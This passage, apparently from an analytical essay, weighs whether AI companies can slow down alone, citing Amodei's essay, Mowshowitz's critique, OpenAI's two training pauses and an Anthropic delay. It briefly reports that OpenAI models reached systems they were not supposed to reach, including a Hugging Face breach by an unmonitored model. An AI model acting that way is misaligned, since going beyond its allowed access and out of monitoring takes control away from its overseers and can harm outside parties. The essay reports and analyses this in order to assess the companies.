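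Amodei accepts that this strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic makes others race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that its best safety practices are still far from adequate. He adds that Anthropic could also set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes. Mowshowitz thinks the danger is real and that Anthropic has slowed down too little, which is almost the reverse of the charge that it exaggerates the danger to hold others back.

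Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not. The November delay fits Amodei's description better than the August claim that no pause was necessary, which let Anthropic keep working while OpenAI stopped.

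### Competition and the length of the pauses

These cases contradict the strongest version of the claim about competition, that no leading company can slow down alone. "Pacing the Frontier" came close to making this claim, and within weeks OpenAI had paused some of its training without waiting for anyone else. Its two pauses totaled 25 days and stopped only part of its work. Anthropic then announced a longer delay to one stage of its work.

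All of these pauses were much shorter than the slowdown insiders say they want. Amodei's extra year or two would be roughly 9 to 17 times as long as six weeks. Neither company wants to slow down for that long unless rivals face the same limits, so a short pause is weak evidence that a company would accept a long one.

The rivals also showed little sign of matching each other's pauses. When OpenAI stopped some training in August, Anthropic had just argued that it did not need to. When Anthropic announced its delay in November, OpenAI responded the same day by supporting common standards and pointing to the pause it had already completed. Each company may have felt able to slow down because the other had done so, or expected to do so soon, but neither gave this as a reason.

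OpenAI's pauses came after its models had reached systems they were not supposed to reach. Competition did not prevent the pauses, but it may have affected how well the company prepared beforehand. For example, the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI was not monitoring, and a company under less pressure might have extended its monitoring sooner. No published document shows that OpenAI considered this and decided against it because of a rival.

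The cases also come only from leading companies. A company that is behind is less able to pause, and it has no reason to announce a decision not to. The behaviour of these two companies therefore cannot show what Meta or xAI would do after a similar breach.

Freedman told Axios in August that how long and how strong the companies' efforts were would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Anthropic's delay will test both. If a rival releases a much stronger model before January and Anthropic still waits until it has met its higher standard, that would be better evidence of restraint under competition than any of the pauses that ended in 2026. If Anthropic starts the run early, or starts on time without showing what has improved, that would be evidence against such restraint.
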